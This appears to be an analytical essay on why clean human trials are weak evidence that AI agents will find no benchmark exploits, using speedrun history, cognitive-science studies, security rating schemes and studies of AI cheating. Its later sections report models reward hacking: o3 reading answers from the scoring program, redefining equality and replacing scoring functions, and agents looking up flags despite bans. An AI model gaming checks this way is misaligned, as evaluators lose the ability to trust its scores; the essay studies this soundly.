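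The other case is Lightning 4-2, a faster route through World 4-2. A maker of tool-assisted runs described it in 2018, and players considered it too hard for a person. Niftski used it to set a record in September 2023. On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished the game in 4:54.299, two frames slower than the best tool-assisted run under human rules. Players at this level may need thousands of attempts for one improvement, so although a few experts can perform these tricks, someone trying them for an afternoon is very unlikely to succeed.

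In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, a tool-assisted run can write its own code by pressing buttons 4,000 times a second, according to TASVideos. That is about 67 presses per frame, far more than a person could make with any amount of practice.

But people can reach the same ending by another route. Hackaday describes a simpler version of the exploit in which the player arranges objects on the screen, then uses a glitch with a pipe to make the game run the objects' positions as code. At the time of that article, the human record was around three minutes. No person could ever perform the 4-kilohertz version, but someone who had studied only that version might have missed that people could still skip to the end of the game.

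The amount of code is a similar barrier. The music in IgorOliveira66X's run came with a package of 48,959 bytes. At SethBling's pace of 331 bytes an hour, a person would need about 148 hours to enter it, without making a serious mistake. At four bytes per frame, which the run's input method reaches, entering it takes less than three and a half minutes.

### A person and a machine on one console

*Triforce% OoT ACE Showcase*, by dwangoAC (Cecil's online name), describes a 53-minute performance of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* on an unmodified cartridge at the charity event Summer Games Done Quick in 2022. A person and a machine shared the work. For years, players had traded rumours about a way to obtain the Triforce, a magical object that the hero can never collect in the original game. The team used ACE to add scenes in which he does.

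*Triforce% run in Ocarina of Time*, by N64 Squid, describes how a speedrunner called Savestate played the first part by hand. He collected a sword and some money, locked the camera in place and picked up a rock. Without being able to see where he was going, he carried the rock to a path where the game removed it from memory. The game continued to update the rock anyway, and so wrote numbers over whatever now occupied that memory. Savestate then turned the hero to face an exact direction, which completed the setup, and TASBot took over the controllers to send in the new scenes, music and voices.

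Savestate was the only member of a team of more than 25 who could do the setup by hand. The others tested their work on a modified copy of the game that made the setup unnecessary. If the team had tested one member chosen at random, it would almost certainly have concluded that no human could perform the setup.

The skill could be taught, though. Savestate wrote notes on how to do the setup by hand. *Legend of Zelda*, by Cecil, Sauraen and Taylor, lists those notes among the materials for a later live demonstration at the hacker conference DEF CON, with Taylor as the speedrunner. Other players had been using ACE in this game since 2019 and finishing it in under ten minutes, according to Zelda Dungeon's *Ocarina of Time Speedrunners Obtain the Triforce in Wild Beta Showcase*.

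TASBot's part is much harder for a human to perform. dwangoAC writes that a perfect human player could in principle do a version of it much more slowly, but that doing it at full speed would require pressing buttons on four controllers 480 times a second. Scripts generated the inputs by turning the team's programs into button presses, so there was no human performance to imitate.

Tools sometimes handle steps that a person could perform. For an earlier show with *Pokémon Red*, Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter needed to reset the console within a window of about 20 milliseconds. They considered this possible for a person, but ran a wire from the replay device to the console instead. By the earlier formula for timing errors, a typical pianist would hit that window a little less than four times in ten, which is good enough for someone who can try again but too risky in front of a live audience.

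### Forecasts of the impossible

Where people caught up, they did so without faster reflexes, by finding setups that replaced fast inputs with careful positioning or held buttons, and then practising for a long time. Calling a trick "humanly impossible" had meant predicting that nobody would find such a setup and put in the practice. That is harder to judge than how fast a finger can move, because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

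Experts can also be wrong about whether an exploit exists. In March 2025, a player accidentally crashed *The Lost Levels*, and others found that the crash allowed arbitrary code execution. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* (2026) reports that this made people wonder whether the same was possible in the original *Super Mario Bros.*, on which the sequel is based. threecreepio, who had worked on the sequel, began looking while "confident that it was of course not possible", and spent much of 2025 giving up and starting again.

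One obstacle was an enemy that walked the wrong way. The team solved this by finishing the game once first, because a second playthrough replaces that enemy with one that turns to face Mario. About a year after the search began, they had a working exploit in the disk version of the game, which many players had thought was too well studied to contain one. Nobody had found the exploit before then, so even players with perfect timing could not have used it.

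This exploit may not remain limited to machines either. Kotaku reports that it needs many pixel-perfect inputs and is still slower than playing the game normally, so speedrunners have little reason to practise it. Even for a machine, a perfect list of inputs works only some of the time, because the result depends partly on how two of the console's clocks line up at power-on.

These stories probably make such forecasts look worse than they are, because a trick gets a news article only when a person finally performs it. Nobody seems to have counted the tricks that remain confined to tool-assisted runs. The evidence that people made these forecasts is also uneven. threecreepio recorded a personal mistake, but Kotaku Australia wrote that people once thought the credits warp nearly impossible for a human and didn't identify who thought so, or when.

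The forecasts that held up were about a particular method. In the years since Masterjun's demonstration in January 2014, nobody has entered 48 bytes of code per frame by hand, and it is safe to assume nobody will. A broader forecast that no human could skip to the credits of *Super Mario World* would have been wrong by July 2014.

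## Why human testers call a route impractical

Speedrunners who called a trick impossible for people had often studied the game for years, and some were still wrong. A pilot tester may reach the same verdict after an afternoon. When testers say "Nobody would do that," it can be a good estimate of the effort involved, but they may also say it because the route seems improper or because their job gives them no reason to try it. Testers don't judge other routes at all because they never think of them.

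### The tester's costs and the tester's pay

A tester who must quickly judge whether a route's expected cost, *c*/*p*, is below the value of success, *V*, will probably use their own figures. A tester who says "nobody would do that" about the $200 exploit that works once in 10,000 tries is right about people working by hand but wrong about an agent that pays a cent a try.

The tester's *V* can also be wrong for the agent. Suppose a tester earns $30 an hour and the honest solution takes four hours. An exploit that saves two hours would cut their pay by $60, so a purely selfish tester would avoid it even if it took no effort. With a flat fee of $120, the tester would want to save two hours, but would have to search without knowing whether a shortcut exists. An hour-long search is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one half.

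These sums are invented, and people don't work only for money; some testers enjoy hunting for bugs. But testers are usually told to do the task, and METR's guide, for example, treated loopholes as a secondary concern. Neither pay scheme rewards a tester for writing down a route they noticed but would never use.

### What comes to mind

A tester can only judge the routes they think of. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and concluded that people by default consider actions that are both likely to occur and generally valuable. An exploit is usually neither, because few people use it and most testers would consider it a bad way to do the job.

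In *What Comes to Mind?* (2018), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues tested a similar idea with 40 everyday quantities. One group of 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount of each, and another 100 gave the first number that came to mind. For the percentage of students who cheat on a high-school exam, the mean estimates were 33 for the average and about 2 for the ideal, while the first number to come to mind averaged 19.5. The first numbers fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

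In a second experiment, 400 participants read about an invented hobby called flubbing. They saw how many minutes each of 100 people had spent on it, with a grade for how healthy that amount was. Half the participants learned that more flubbing was healthier, and the other half learned that too much was dangerous. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes in the first group and 34 in the second. Their estimates of the average amount were much closer, at 49 and 41 minutes, so most of the difference in the first numbers came from which amounts seemed healthy.

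Bear and colleagues then compared two models of how commonness and goodness affect the chance that an option comes to mind. A model that multiplies the two fitted the answers much better than one that adds them. An exploit that seems a tenth as common and a tenth as good as the normal solution would come to mind a tenth as often if the two add, but only a hundredth as often if they multiply.

Flubbing is very different from testing a benchmark. The participants named a number within seconds, with nothing at stake, while a tester may spend hours on a task and get stuck, and being stuck is a good reason to think of something strange. The result supports the idea that exploits are slow to come to mind, but a designer can't use it to estimate how many a tester will miss.

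People may also dismiss an option that somebody else suggests. In Phillips and Cushman (2017), *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, participants read about problems such as a car breaking down on the way to the airport, and judged whether responses to them were possible. The 144 responses included ordinary ones, such as taking a taxi; physically impossible ones, such as levitating; immoral ones, such as hijacking a car; and irrational ones, such as selling the car in return for a ride.

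*By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017) reports an experiment in which half of the participants had 1.5 seconds to answer. They called the immoral and irrational responses impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with unlimited time rarely did. Watkins and Brandt replicated the basic finding in 2019.

Spending 167 hours to win $200 is like selling a car for a ride, so a hurried tester might well say "impossible" and mean "silly". However, a tester has far longer than 1.5 seconds to answer, and the effect mostly disappeared when people had time to reflect. The participants also had the option in front of them, and time to reflect doesn't help a tester who never thinks of the exploit.

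Newer work complicates the claim that people think mainly of good options. Nautilus' *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to a zoo where they had time to see only one animal. People still thought of large, dangerous animals first, before they settled on something cute. Options that are typical of a category may come to mind even when they are useless. If so, a security specialist who thinks of scoring programs as things that break might think of an exploit right away, while an equally clever specialist in the task's subject might not.

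In a commentary with the same title as the 2019 review, *How We Know What Not To Think*, Flores-Kanter (2020) argues that the account should also include emotion. Boredom seems an obvious candidate when a route is tedious, but the experiments above did not test it.

### Losses in the middle of a plan

Many exploits incur a loss before they produce a gain. The program that jumped off the pyramid in *Q\*bert* lost a life and then earned enough points to regain it. A person who dismissed the plan because it loses a life would never work out that the points earn the life back.

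*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) looked for this habit in 46 volunteers, whose pay depended partly on how well they did. They used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen, and each move won or lost points. They had to plan two to eight moves ahead, choosing among 4 to 256 possible sequences. Some moves carried a large loss of 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third. The largest reward was 140 points in all three groups.

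In the first group, at least one of the best sequences always avoided the large loss, so people could ignore everything beyond it and still find a best sequence. In the other two groups, the best sequence sometimes went through the loss. All three groups ignored what lay beyond it about equally often. The researchers estimated that 40 of the 46 volunteers were more likely to stop planning after a large loss than after other moves. Disliking losses more than they liked gains did not fully explain this.

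In a simplified version of their model, a person stops looking with probability *g* after a large loss and counts the rest of the plan as zero. A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is really worth 70 points, but on average it looks like

−70 + (1 − g) × 140.

This falls below zero once *g* is above one half. The same calculation applies to the script from the $200 example, which costs $60 to write and then $100 in tries, leaving a true profit of $40. If the tester stops after spending the $60 with probability *g*, the profit appears to be −60 + (1 − *g*) × 100 dollars, and the script seems to lose money once *g* is above 0.4.

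In the experiment, volunteers often accepted an early loss of 70 to reach the 140 behind it when the plan was short, but they tended to miss the same opportunity when it came later in a longer plan. A tester might therefore accept two hours of scripting as a first step but overlook an exploit that needs several normal moves, then a deliberate failure, and then a payoff. The volunteers also knew every move and how much it would gain or lose them, which testers rarely know.

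### Separating the reasons

None of these experiments asked testers which routes they had noticed and dropped. A study could do so by planting an exploit that takes a known amount of effort and has a known chance of success per try. After working on the task normally, each tester would list every shortcut they had thought of, estimate the effort each would take, and explain why they hadn't used it. They would have to do this before being asked about any particular exploit, because that question would reveal it.

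The researchers would then describe the planted exploit alongside a fake one and ask the testers which they had noticed. The number who claim to have noticed the fake would help show how far to trust such memories. Finally, the researchers would randomly divide the testers into three groups for a second attempt. One group would get the original instructions, another would get permission to use the exploit and a bonus for doing so, and the third would get both plus a script that makes the tries for them.

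Suppose that, among testers who had listed the exploit, 5% used it under the original instructions, 35% when given permission and a bonus, and 90% when also given the script. About 30 percentage points would then reflect refusal or a lack of reward, and about 55 would reflect the effort of doing it by hand. Testers who had not listed the exploit would count as not having seen it. If 40% of 300 testers had listed it, each of the three groups would include about 40 of them, and the 35% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 points. That is precise enough to separate the main causes, but not to rank tasks by them.

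### How security evaluators rate practicality

Computer security has a formal way of recording that an attack is too much trouble. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for evaluating the security of products, evaluators rate an attack on five factors:

- elapsed time, or how long the attack takes
- expertise, or how much skill it demands
- knowledge of the target, including design details that the public may not have
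- window of opportunity, or how much access the attacker needs
- equipment, from ordinary tools to specially built ones

Evaluators turn the factors into points, which place the attack in one of five categories: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or Beyond High. At the strictest level, a product has to resist attacks up to High, and evaluators don't have to look for harder ones. If they find one anyway, they report it as a "residual vulnerability" and record its rating on each of the five factors. Someone reading the report years later can check whether those ratings still hold, which they couldn't do if a tester had dismissed the attack without recording why.

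The method can also miss flaws that are very demanding to exploit. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from a Swedish certification body, states that evaluators typically won't recognise such flaws, so it asks them to report only residual flaws in the next category up. A report on a product tested against Basic attackers would list Enhanced-Basic flaws but could leave out Moderate ones, so it might give no warning if attackers later improved by two categories.

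The ratings can depend heavily on the method of attack. For example, a puzzle game might have a five-digit lock that skips to the ending. The designer expects players to work out the code from clues, but the lock accepts unlimited guesses. There are 100,000 codes, so trying them in order takes 50,000 guesses on average. A person who needs six seconds per guess would take about 83 hours on average, while a script that makes 20 guesses a second would take about 42 minutes on average and 83 minutes at most.

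The table scores both on an invented scale from 0 (no obstacle) to 3 (nearly prohibitive), much simpler than the official points. The person has one four-hour session and the agent has one two-hour run.

| Factor | Person guessing by hand | Agent with a script |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 2 | 0 |
| Expertise | 0 | 1 |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 1 |
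| Total | 5 | 2 |

The person gets through only 2,400 codes in the session, a 2.4% chance of success, while the agent has time for all of them. Under Common Criteria, evaluators look for the minimum an attacker needs, so they should use the second column even when every likely attacker is human, because a person can write a script too. But a pilot tester holding a controller will naturally think in terms of the first column.

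The standard also lets evaluators replace some physical testing with calculation, for example when a first test shows that an attack would probably succeed after a certain number of attempts. If a product's documents state how many guesses are possible per minute, evaluators have to check that figure independently, and for the lock, that check alone would reveal the exploit.

Some ratings also separate finding an attack from carrying it out. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, scores each phase separately, then adds the points together because a complete attack needs both. The total suits an attacker who starts from nothing, but overstates the difficulty for one who is given a finished script and only has to run it, as any agent after the first might be.

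### Tedium as a defence

Suppose the game's designer now wants to discourage guessing. The designer could add confirmation menus that take a person three seconds to click through, or make the game wait three seconds after each wrong code. A human tester would notice little difference between the two, because either change raises the average search from 83 hours to 125.

The menus slow the agent far less than the enforced wait does. If the script clears the menus in a twentieth of a second, each guess takes a tenth of a second instead of a twentieth, and a two-hour run still covers 72% of the codes. The enforced wait limits the same run to about 2,360 codes, or 2.4%. Menus work by adding tedium, which barely slows a script, but the script can't shorten the wait.

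Even the wait is only a partial defence, because if 1,000 agents each faced their own copy of the game with its own code, about 24 would succeed. If the lock instead closed for good after five wrong codes, each agent's chance would be one in 20,000, and probably none would succeed.

Some barriers in real software have relied, at least in part, on nobody bothering to get past them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The flaw caused trouble only when a single video frame was divided into tens of thousands of parts instead of the usual handful, which nobody would do by accident. Automated tools and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years before Anthropic's model found it, although Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical.

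### Ratings that go out of date

Rating a route by the time or expertise it requires means making assumptions about the attacker and their tools. In March 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding security flaws than at exploiting them. It had turned a set of known browser flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later, they reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a new model available only to selected organisations, did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment.

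They also write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. They don't say how often this failed. Still, a rating of "requires an expert" means much less if a beginner can get a working exploit from a model overnight.

Anthropic has an interest in describing its model as powerful, so outside evidence is useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examined about fifteen security benchmarks and called Mythos a major advance in developing exploits. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If that holds more widely, restricting access to one model does little to keep an old rating valid.

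The costs Carlini and colleagues report also show how easy it is to misjudge the cost of a search. About 1,000 runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 and found a serious 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings. The run that found the serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. In the terms used earlier, *c* was about $20 and *p* about one in 1,000, so the expected cost was roughly $20,000, less whatever the other findings were worth. Someone who knew only that a typical run fails might have given up after ten runs.

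By November 2026, public models could do comparable work on phones. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) gave agents the published fixes for 152 publicly known flaws in Linux, the system Android phones run on, as a starting point. The agents produced 17 exploits that passed independent checks. Successful cases took a median of 14.3 agent-hours and cost a median of $321, which would buy less than 11 hours of a person's time at $30 an hour. Among the cases the researchers could trace to Google's Pixel phones, the fix took a median of 181 days to arrive.

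The $321 figure excludes failed attempts. If each of the 152 candidates had cost that much, the total would be about $2,900 per working exploit. That is still far less than a specialist would charge for months of work, so a rating that assumed months would now be badly wrong. Anthropic's product page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, describes defences built on last year's assumptions as "already behind". The page is marketing, but the evidence supports its claim for these two factors.

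### Agents that dismiss routes too

Agents can also be too quick to call a route impractical. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems on a practice network of 46 machines, built for a military cyber defence exercise. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, and each had three runs lasting two to five and a half hours. Both surveyed the network well, but neither got beyond the first machines.

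One system never got in. Because the software's version number didn't seem to match, it rejected an exploit that might have worked. A skilled person would typically have tried it anyway. The other system got in on all three runs but lost its connection eight times in total. After each loss, it got back in the same way and kept exploring without first making the connection more stable. Tung and colleagues also found that both systems searched too narrowly.

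The study had no human comparison group, so its account of what skilled people would do rests on the researchers' own experience. It also used only six runs and a model that is now more than a year old. Even so, the study shows that an agent can have the time and tools for a route and still fail to use it because of an untested assumption. Models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up some human ideas about what isn't worth trying, although the study didn't look into this.

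Changing the software around the model can correct much of this. Tung and colleagues built a system that tries each candidate exploit separately instead of letting a model rule it out by reasoning. They report that it cut the time needed to prepare an exercise from months to days. Getting a paid tester to try every route they consider hopeless would be much harder.

Carlini and colleagues kept agents from searching too narrowly by telling each one to focus on a different file. To save money, they first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and started with the highest-rated files. This rating is a cheaper and more systematic version of a tester's first impression, and it can fail in the same way. If the budget runs out early, no agent will have opened the files rated 1, even if one of them contains an easily exploited flaw.

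## What human trials can and cannot show about exploits

A trial is clean if no tester uses or reports an exploit. The task may have no exploit, or the testers may never have tried the route that works. The argument for treating clean trials with caution has four premises:

1. A human trial records only the routes that people tried.
2. People mostly try routes that are cheap for a person and seem acceptable.
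3. The same routes have different costs for agents.
4. Agents use exploits at least some of the time when it pays.

For these reasons, a clean human trial is weak evidence that agents will find no exploit. Agents may still find none, because some tasks have no exploits.

Most human baselines were not meant to find exploits. Kwa and colleagues report that testers for HCAST, one of METR's sets of software tasks, earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other people, and that METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Conditions like these are a reason not to treat a baseline that reveals no exploits as a security check, but designers do sometimes rely on human testing for that. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that METR had tried its tasks on people and on language-model agents partly to make the tasks robust to cheating.

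### Twenty testers and no exploit

Suppose 20 people try a task and none of them uses an exploit. Let *q* be the chance that one such person would use one. If the testers are independent, all 20 come up clean with probability (1 − *q*)^20. The largest *q* that would still produce a clean trial 5% of the time is given by

(1 − q)^20 = 0.05, and so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of similar people would use an exploit under the same conditions. Getting that figure below 1% would take 299 testers, none of whom used an exploit, and would cost about $72,000 at $30 an hour for an eight-hour task.

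The calculation also assumes that the designer notices every exploit. If reviewers catch only half, the bound doubles to about 28%. "Similar people" means people with the same skills, instructions, tools, time and pay. Kang and colleagues found that published baselines often omit such details, so readers may not be able to tell whom the bound covers.

The calculation gives no bound for an agent, because *q* describes people. In the earlier example of a five-digit lock, a person guessing by hand for four hours had a 2.4% chance of opening it. Even if 20 people did nothing but guess codes, there would be a 62% chance that all of them failed. The agent's script would open the lock in every two-hour run. A designer can apply the human result to agents only by assuming that agents resemble people in the relevant ways, and a trial without agents can't test that assumption.

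When none of 20 testers uses an exploit, the designer should think it less likely that the task has one. How much less likely depends on each tester's chance of using an exploit if there was one, which the designer can't tell from the trial. Suppose the designer starts with even odds that the task has an exploit an agent could use. If each tester had a 1% chance of using it, there would be an 82% chance that none of the 20 did, and the designer's estimate should fall only from 50% to 45%. If each had a 14% chance, the estimate should fall to about 5%.

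### Scripts and expensive agents

The time and effort needed to carry out an exploit by hand would matter less if testers routinely wrote scripts. Some do, and a trial that includes them is better evidence. But in the Crucible study, only about one in 20 pairings of a user and a challenge involved automation, even though the users were trying to break the systems. If each of 20 testers had the same 5% chance of writing a script, the chance that none of them would write one is 36%. Being able to write a script also makes no difference if a tester considers the exploit improper.

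Agents are not always cheap. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. An attempt cost an average of $1.37 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, $105 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $235 with GPT-6 Astra, which would pay a $30-an-hour tester for nearly eight hours. An exploit that needs thousands of full attempts could therefore be far too expensive with one model and affordable with another. The earlier figure of one cent a try is realistic only when a script makes the tries within a single run. Agents can also be too slow for a timing exploit, as the real-time game tests showed.

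The argument only needs actions to differ in difficulty for agents and people, though. When an action is harder for agents, human testers may find an exploit that no agent could carry out, and the designer fixes something that didn't need fixing. Finding such exploits doesn't make up for missing the ones that are harder for people, since one missed exploit can be enough to make an agent's score meaningless.

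### METR's study of o3

METR's 2025 study compared agents and people on the same tasks. It used HCAST, whose tasks take people from about a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, a small set of machine-learning research tasks that take about eight hours each. It mainly studied o3, an OpenAI model since superseded.

Some of o3's exploits were elaborate. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer, so o3 wrote code that found that answer in the running scoring program and returned it. The code also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish. In other runs, o3 redefined "equal" so that a comparison always came out true, or replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

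METR found such behavior in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, where it was more than 43 times as common. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually did it in every run. To explain the difference, METR mainly suggests that the model could see the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also give the model the idea of bypassing it. But the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and the software around the model was different.

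The two rates also come from different detection methods. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so a cheating run may score no higher than an honest success. METR therefore had another model flag suspicious HCAST runs for people to check. When METR tried both methods on an older model's RE-Bench runs, it found five cases of cheating, only two of which both methods caught. METR warns that its counts may be significant underestimates.

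In a further experiment, METR ran o3 20 times with each of four instructions added to a RE-Bench task and counted how often its first response described a plan to cheat. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the story was contrived and that o3 may not have believed it. But o3 did seem to recognize that it was cheating. After o3 proposed the exploit on the graphics-chip task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time.

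METR knew of only one case in which a paid human tester had done anything similar to the models' exploits, even though testers had a financial incentive to get the best score possible. But METR notes in a footnote that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and on rare occasions did so. It adds that they might have behaved more like the models if they had been limited to cleverer methods.

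### Inability or restraint

METR doesn't report how many human attempts its remark covers. If they are the 558 that Kwa and colleagues list for the two sets, about 460 were on HCAST and roughly 100 on RE-Bench. At o3's rates, about three of the HCAST attempts and 30 of the RE-Bench attempts would have involved an exploit. One known case is therefore unsurprising for HCAST but far below what o3's rate would predict for RE-Bench. METR may have missed some human cheating, but it seems unlikely to have missed that much because the sessions were recorded.

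Inability does not explain the difference well. One RE-Bench task asks for a faster version of a program that trains a model, and checks that the trained model stays close to a reference copy. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a forum post about a one-week project, points out that an agent can skip the training and submit the reference copy. A machine-learning engineer could do that in minutes. The human testers were skilled professionals, and METR had told them to maximise their scores.

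The participants in METR's study who didn't use the exploit may not have noticed it, or they may have noticed it and declined to use it. METR doesn't report asking them. Restraint seems more likely for at least some of them, because people rarely cheated with the clock either, and starting a clock late takes no skill or insight. The study is therefore good evidence that norms limit what people try, but almost no evidence about exploits that people can see but can't execute.

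The comparison also wasn't quite fair to o3. The human testers knew that METR was recording them to prevent cheating, and this must have discouraged some of them. o3 had no comparable warning in the main runs. In the one-week project, o3 cheated in all ten runs of the training task under the original instructions, and telling it not to copy the reference model didn't help. With a warning in the prompt that cheating would lead to disqualification, it cheated in three of ten. These samples are small, and an AI judge decided what counted as cheating, but a drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance. Part of the gap between o3 and the human testers may therefore come from this difference in warnings.

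Later models have not followed a steady trend. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites METR's figure for GPT-5 across the two sets as 18 of 789 runs (2.3%). When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR estimated the task length at which the model succeeds half the time as about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure reliable. The task lengths came from human baselines, but those baselines could not show how to score the model's exploits.

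### Telling agents not to cheat

Whether an exploit benefits an agent would matter much less if developers could train or instruct agents not to cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested how far instructions help, using 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark based on security competitions in which players break into practice systems to find a secret string called a flag. Twenty-two models tried each challenge once under each of three prompts. The agents could search the web, where solutions to many of the challenges are available.

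One prompt contained no rule about cheating. A second told the agent not to search for the solution or read the flag from the task's own files. The harshest listed the prohibited actions, said that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. An AI judge, a pattern-matching program and a human reviewer then checked the runs. The table covers 21 models. It excludes Grok 4.20 because that model ended most of its attempts under the second prompt without doing anything.

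| Prompt | Attempts that involved cheating | Challenges passed | Passes that involved cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 32% | 205 | 75 |
| Plain ban | 19% | 204 | 30 |
| Ban with threat of failure | 7% | 181 | 8 |

The plain ban removed 45 of the 75 passes that involved cheating, but the total number of passes fell by only one. As on SWE-Bench Pro, the models could apparently have solved many of these challenges honestly. The threat removed another 22 cheating passes without adding any honest ones, so the models may have been unable to solve some of those challenges without help. Each model had only one attempt at each challenge per prompt, so the results for individual models are unreliable, but the overall decline is clear.

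The 32% isn't a rate of deliberate rule-breaking either, because the first prompt didn't forbid searching. NIST counts a route as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the prompt doesn't forbid it. That makes sense for judging a benchmark score, but a model given a search tool could reasonably think it was allowed to use it. The 19% under the plain ban is better evidence of willingness to break rules.

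On *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that asked for valid solutions had only a small effect on reward hacking. The rate varied much more by type of task, from 16.3% in one family of tasks to 82.5% in another. A specific ban backed by a threat may work better than a general request for good work, but these studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison is loose.

Training also affects how often models cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) monitored models on its own security tests, which explicitly limit what an agent may do. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating attempted it in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and concluded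 that the details of training substantially shape the behavior. If so, developers can probably reduce it, but a designer can't assume that the next model will behave like the last one.

Cole and colleagues provide the strongest recent evidence against the premise that agents use exploits. Only 38 of their 2,912 runs (1.3%) contained an attempt to get a score without doing the engineering work. Eight of those attempts earned any reward, and removing that reward lowered no model's average score by more than 0.13 percentage points. The 1.3% rate is much lower than the rates on Cybench or RE-Bench, and the runs include some of the best public models of late 2026.

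However, agents had little to gain from cheating on these tasks. The scoring program ran separately from the agent's workspace, used its own clean copy of the checking code, and tested hidden cases. The builders had also tried to exploit each task before accepting it. One model, GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to guess the random seeds behind a task's private data by brute force, but failed. The result suggests that agents rarely attempt exploits on well-protected tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about a task whose only check was a clean human trial.

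If every run of a task had even a 1.3% chance of an exploit attempt, 100 runs would have a 73% chance of containing at least one. The premise therefore doesn't require agents to cheat often.

### Two audits of Cybench

Kouremetis and colleagues found cheating in 37.1% of Cybench passes across all 22 models when the prompt had no rule. In an earlier count by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Hamin and Edelman report that 0.3% of Cybench logs contained a solution that succeeded through cheating. Much of the apparent gap arises because the first figure is a share of passes and the second is a share of logs.

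| Measure | CAISI (2025) | Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Passes with cheating, as a share of all attempts | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| Passes with cheating, as a share of passes | not given | 37.1% |
| All attempts with cheating, successful or not | not given | 33.0% |

Measured against all attempts, the difference is about 50-fold instead of more than 100-fold. That still needs explaining.

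CAISI searched old logs collected for other purposes, including runs by much older models such as GPT-4o. It found four cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It counted only successes that its staff had confirmed, and described unsuccessful attempts as much more common. For example, every model it checked tried to guess a flag at least once, but no guess worked. Its AI reviewers also scored their confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and NIST reported only cases that averaged at least 5. Hamin and Edelman present 0.3% as a lower bound.

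Kouremetis and colleagues counted cheating more broadly, classing a pass as cheated if the agent had searched for a published solution, even if the search found nothing useful. They also gave agents a search tool, while the agents CAISI caught had reached the web through command-line and Python tools. Easier access probably made a large difference, since 96% of the cheating in the condition with no rule involved the web.

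Another audit, which Kouremetis and colleagues cite, fell in between, with cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. They call their own much higher rate the "ground truth", which seems too strong because the rate depends on the models, tools, instructions and definition of cheating. Their figure is probably the better guide for a designer whose agents can search the web and have no instructions against it.

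Neither audit had a human comparison group, and the original contestants can't serve as one because people posted solutions online only after the competitions ended. A human trial run during the competitions would have missed the exploit of looking up solutions, even if it had caught every exploit people could use at the time.

### Scores above the human baseline

A human baseline can understate how exploitable a task is, how high an honest score could go, or both. A perfect score on an HCAST task is always 1, so a human baseline can't mislead anyone about the maximum, but the task may still have an exploit. In an old video game, an expert may score many times as much as an ordinary tester by playing better, without using an exploit.

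Atari research provides a measure of that second gap. For years, researchers compared programs with a single set of human scores, using

normalised score = 100 × (S − R)/(H − R).

Here *S* is the program's score, *R* is the score from random play and *H* is the human tester's score. Random play gets 0% and the tester gets 100%. Programs that averaged more than 100% were often called superhuman.

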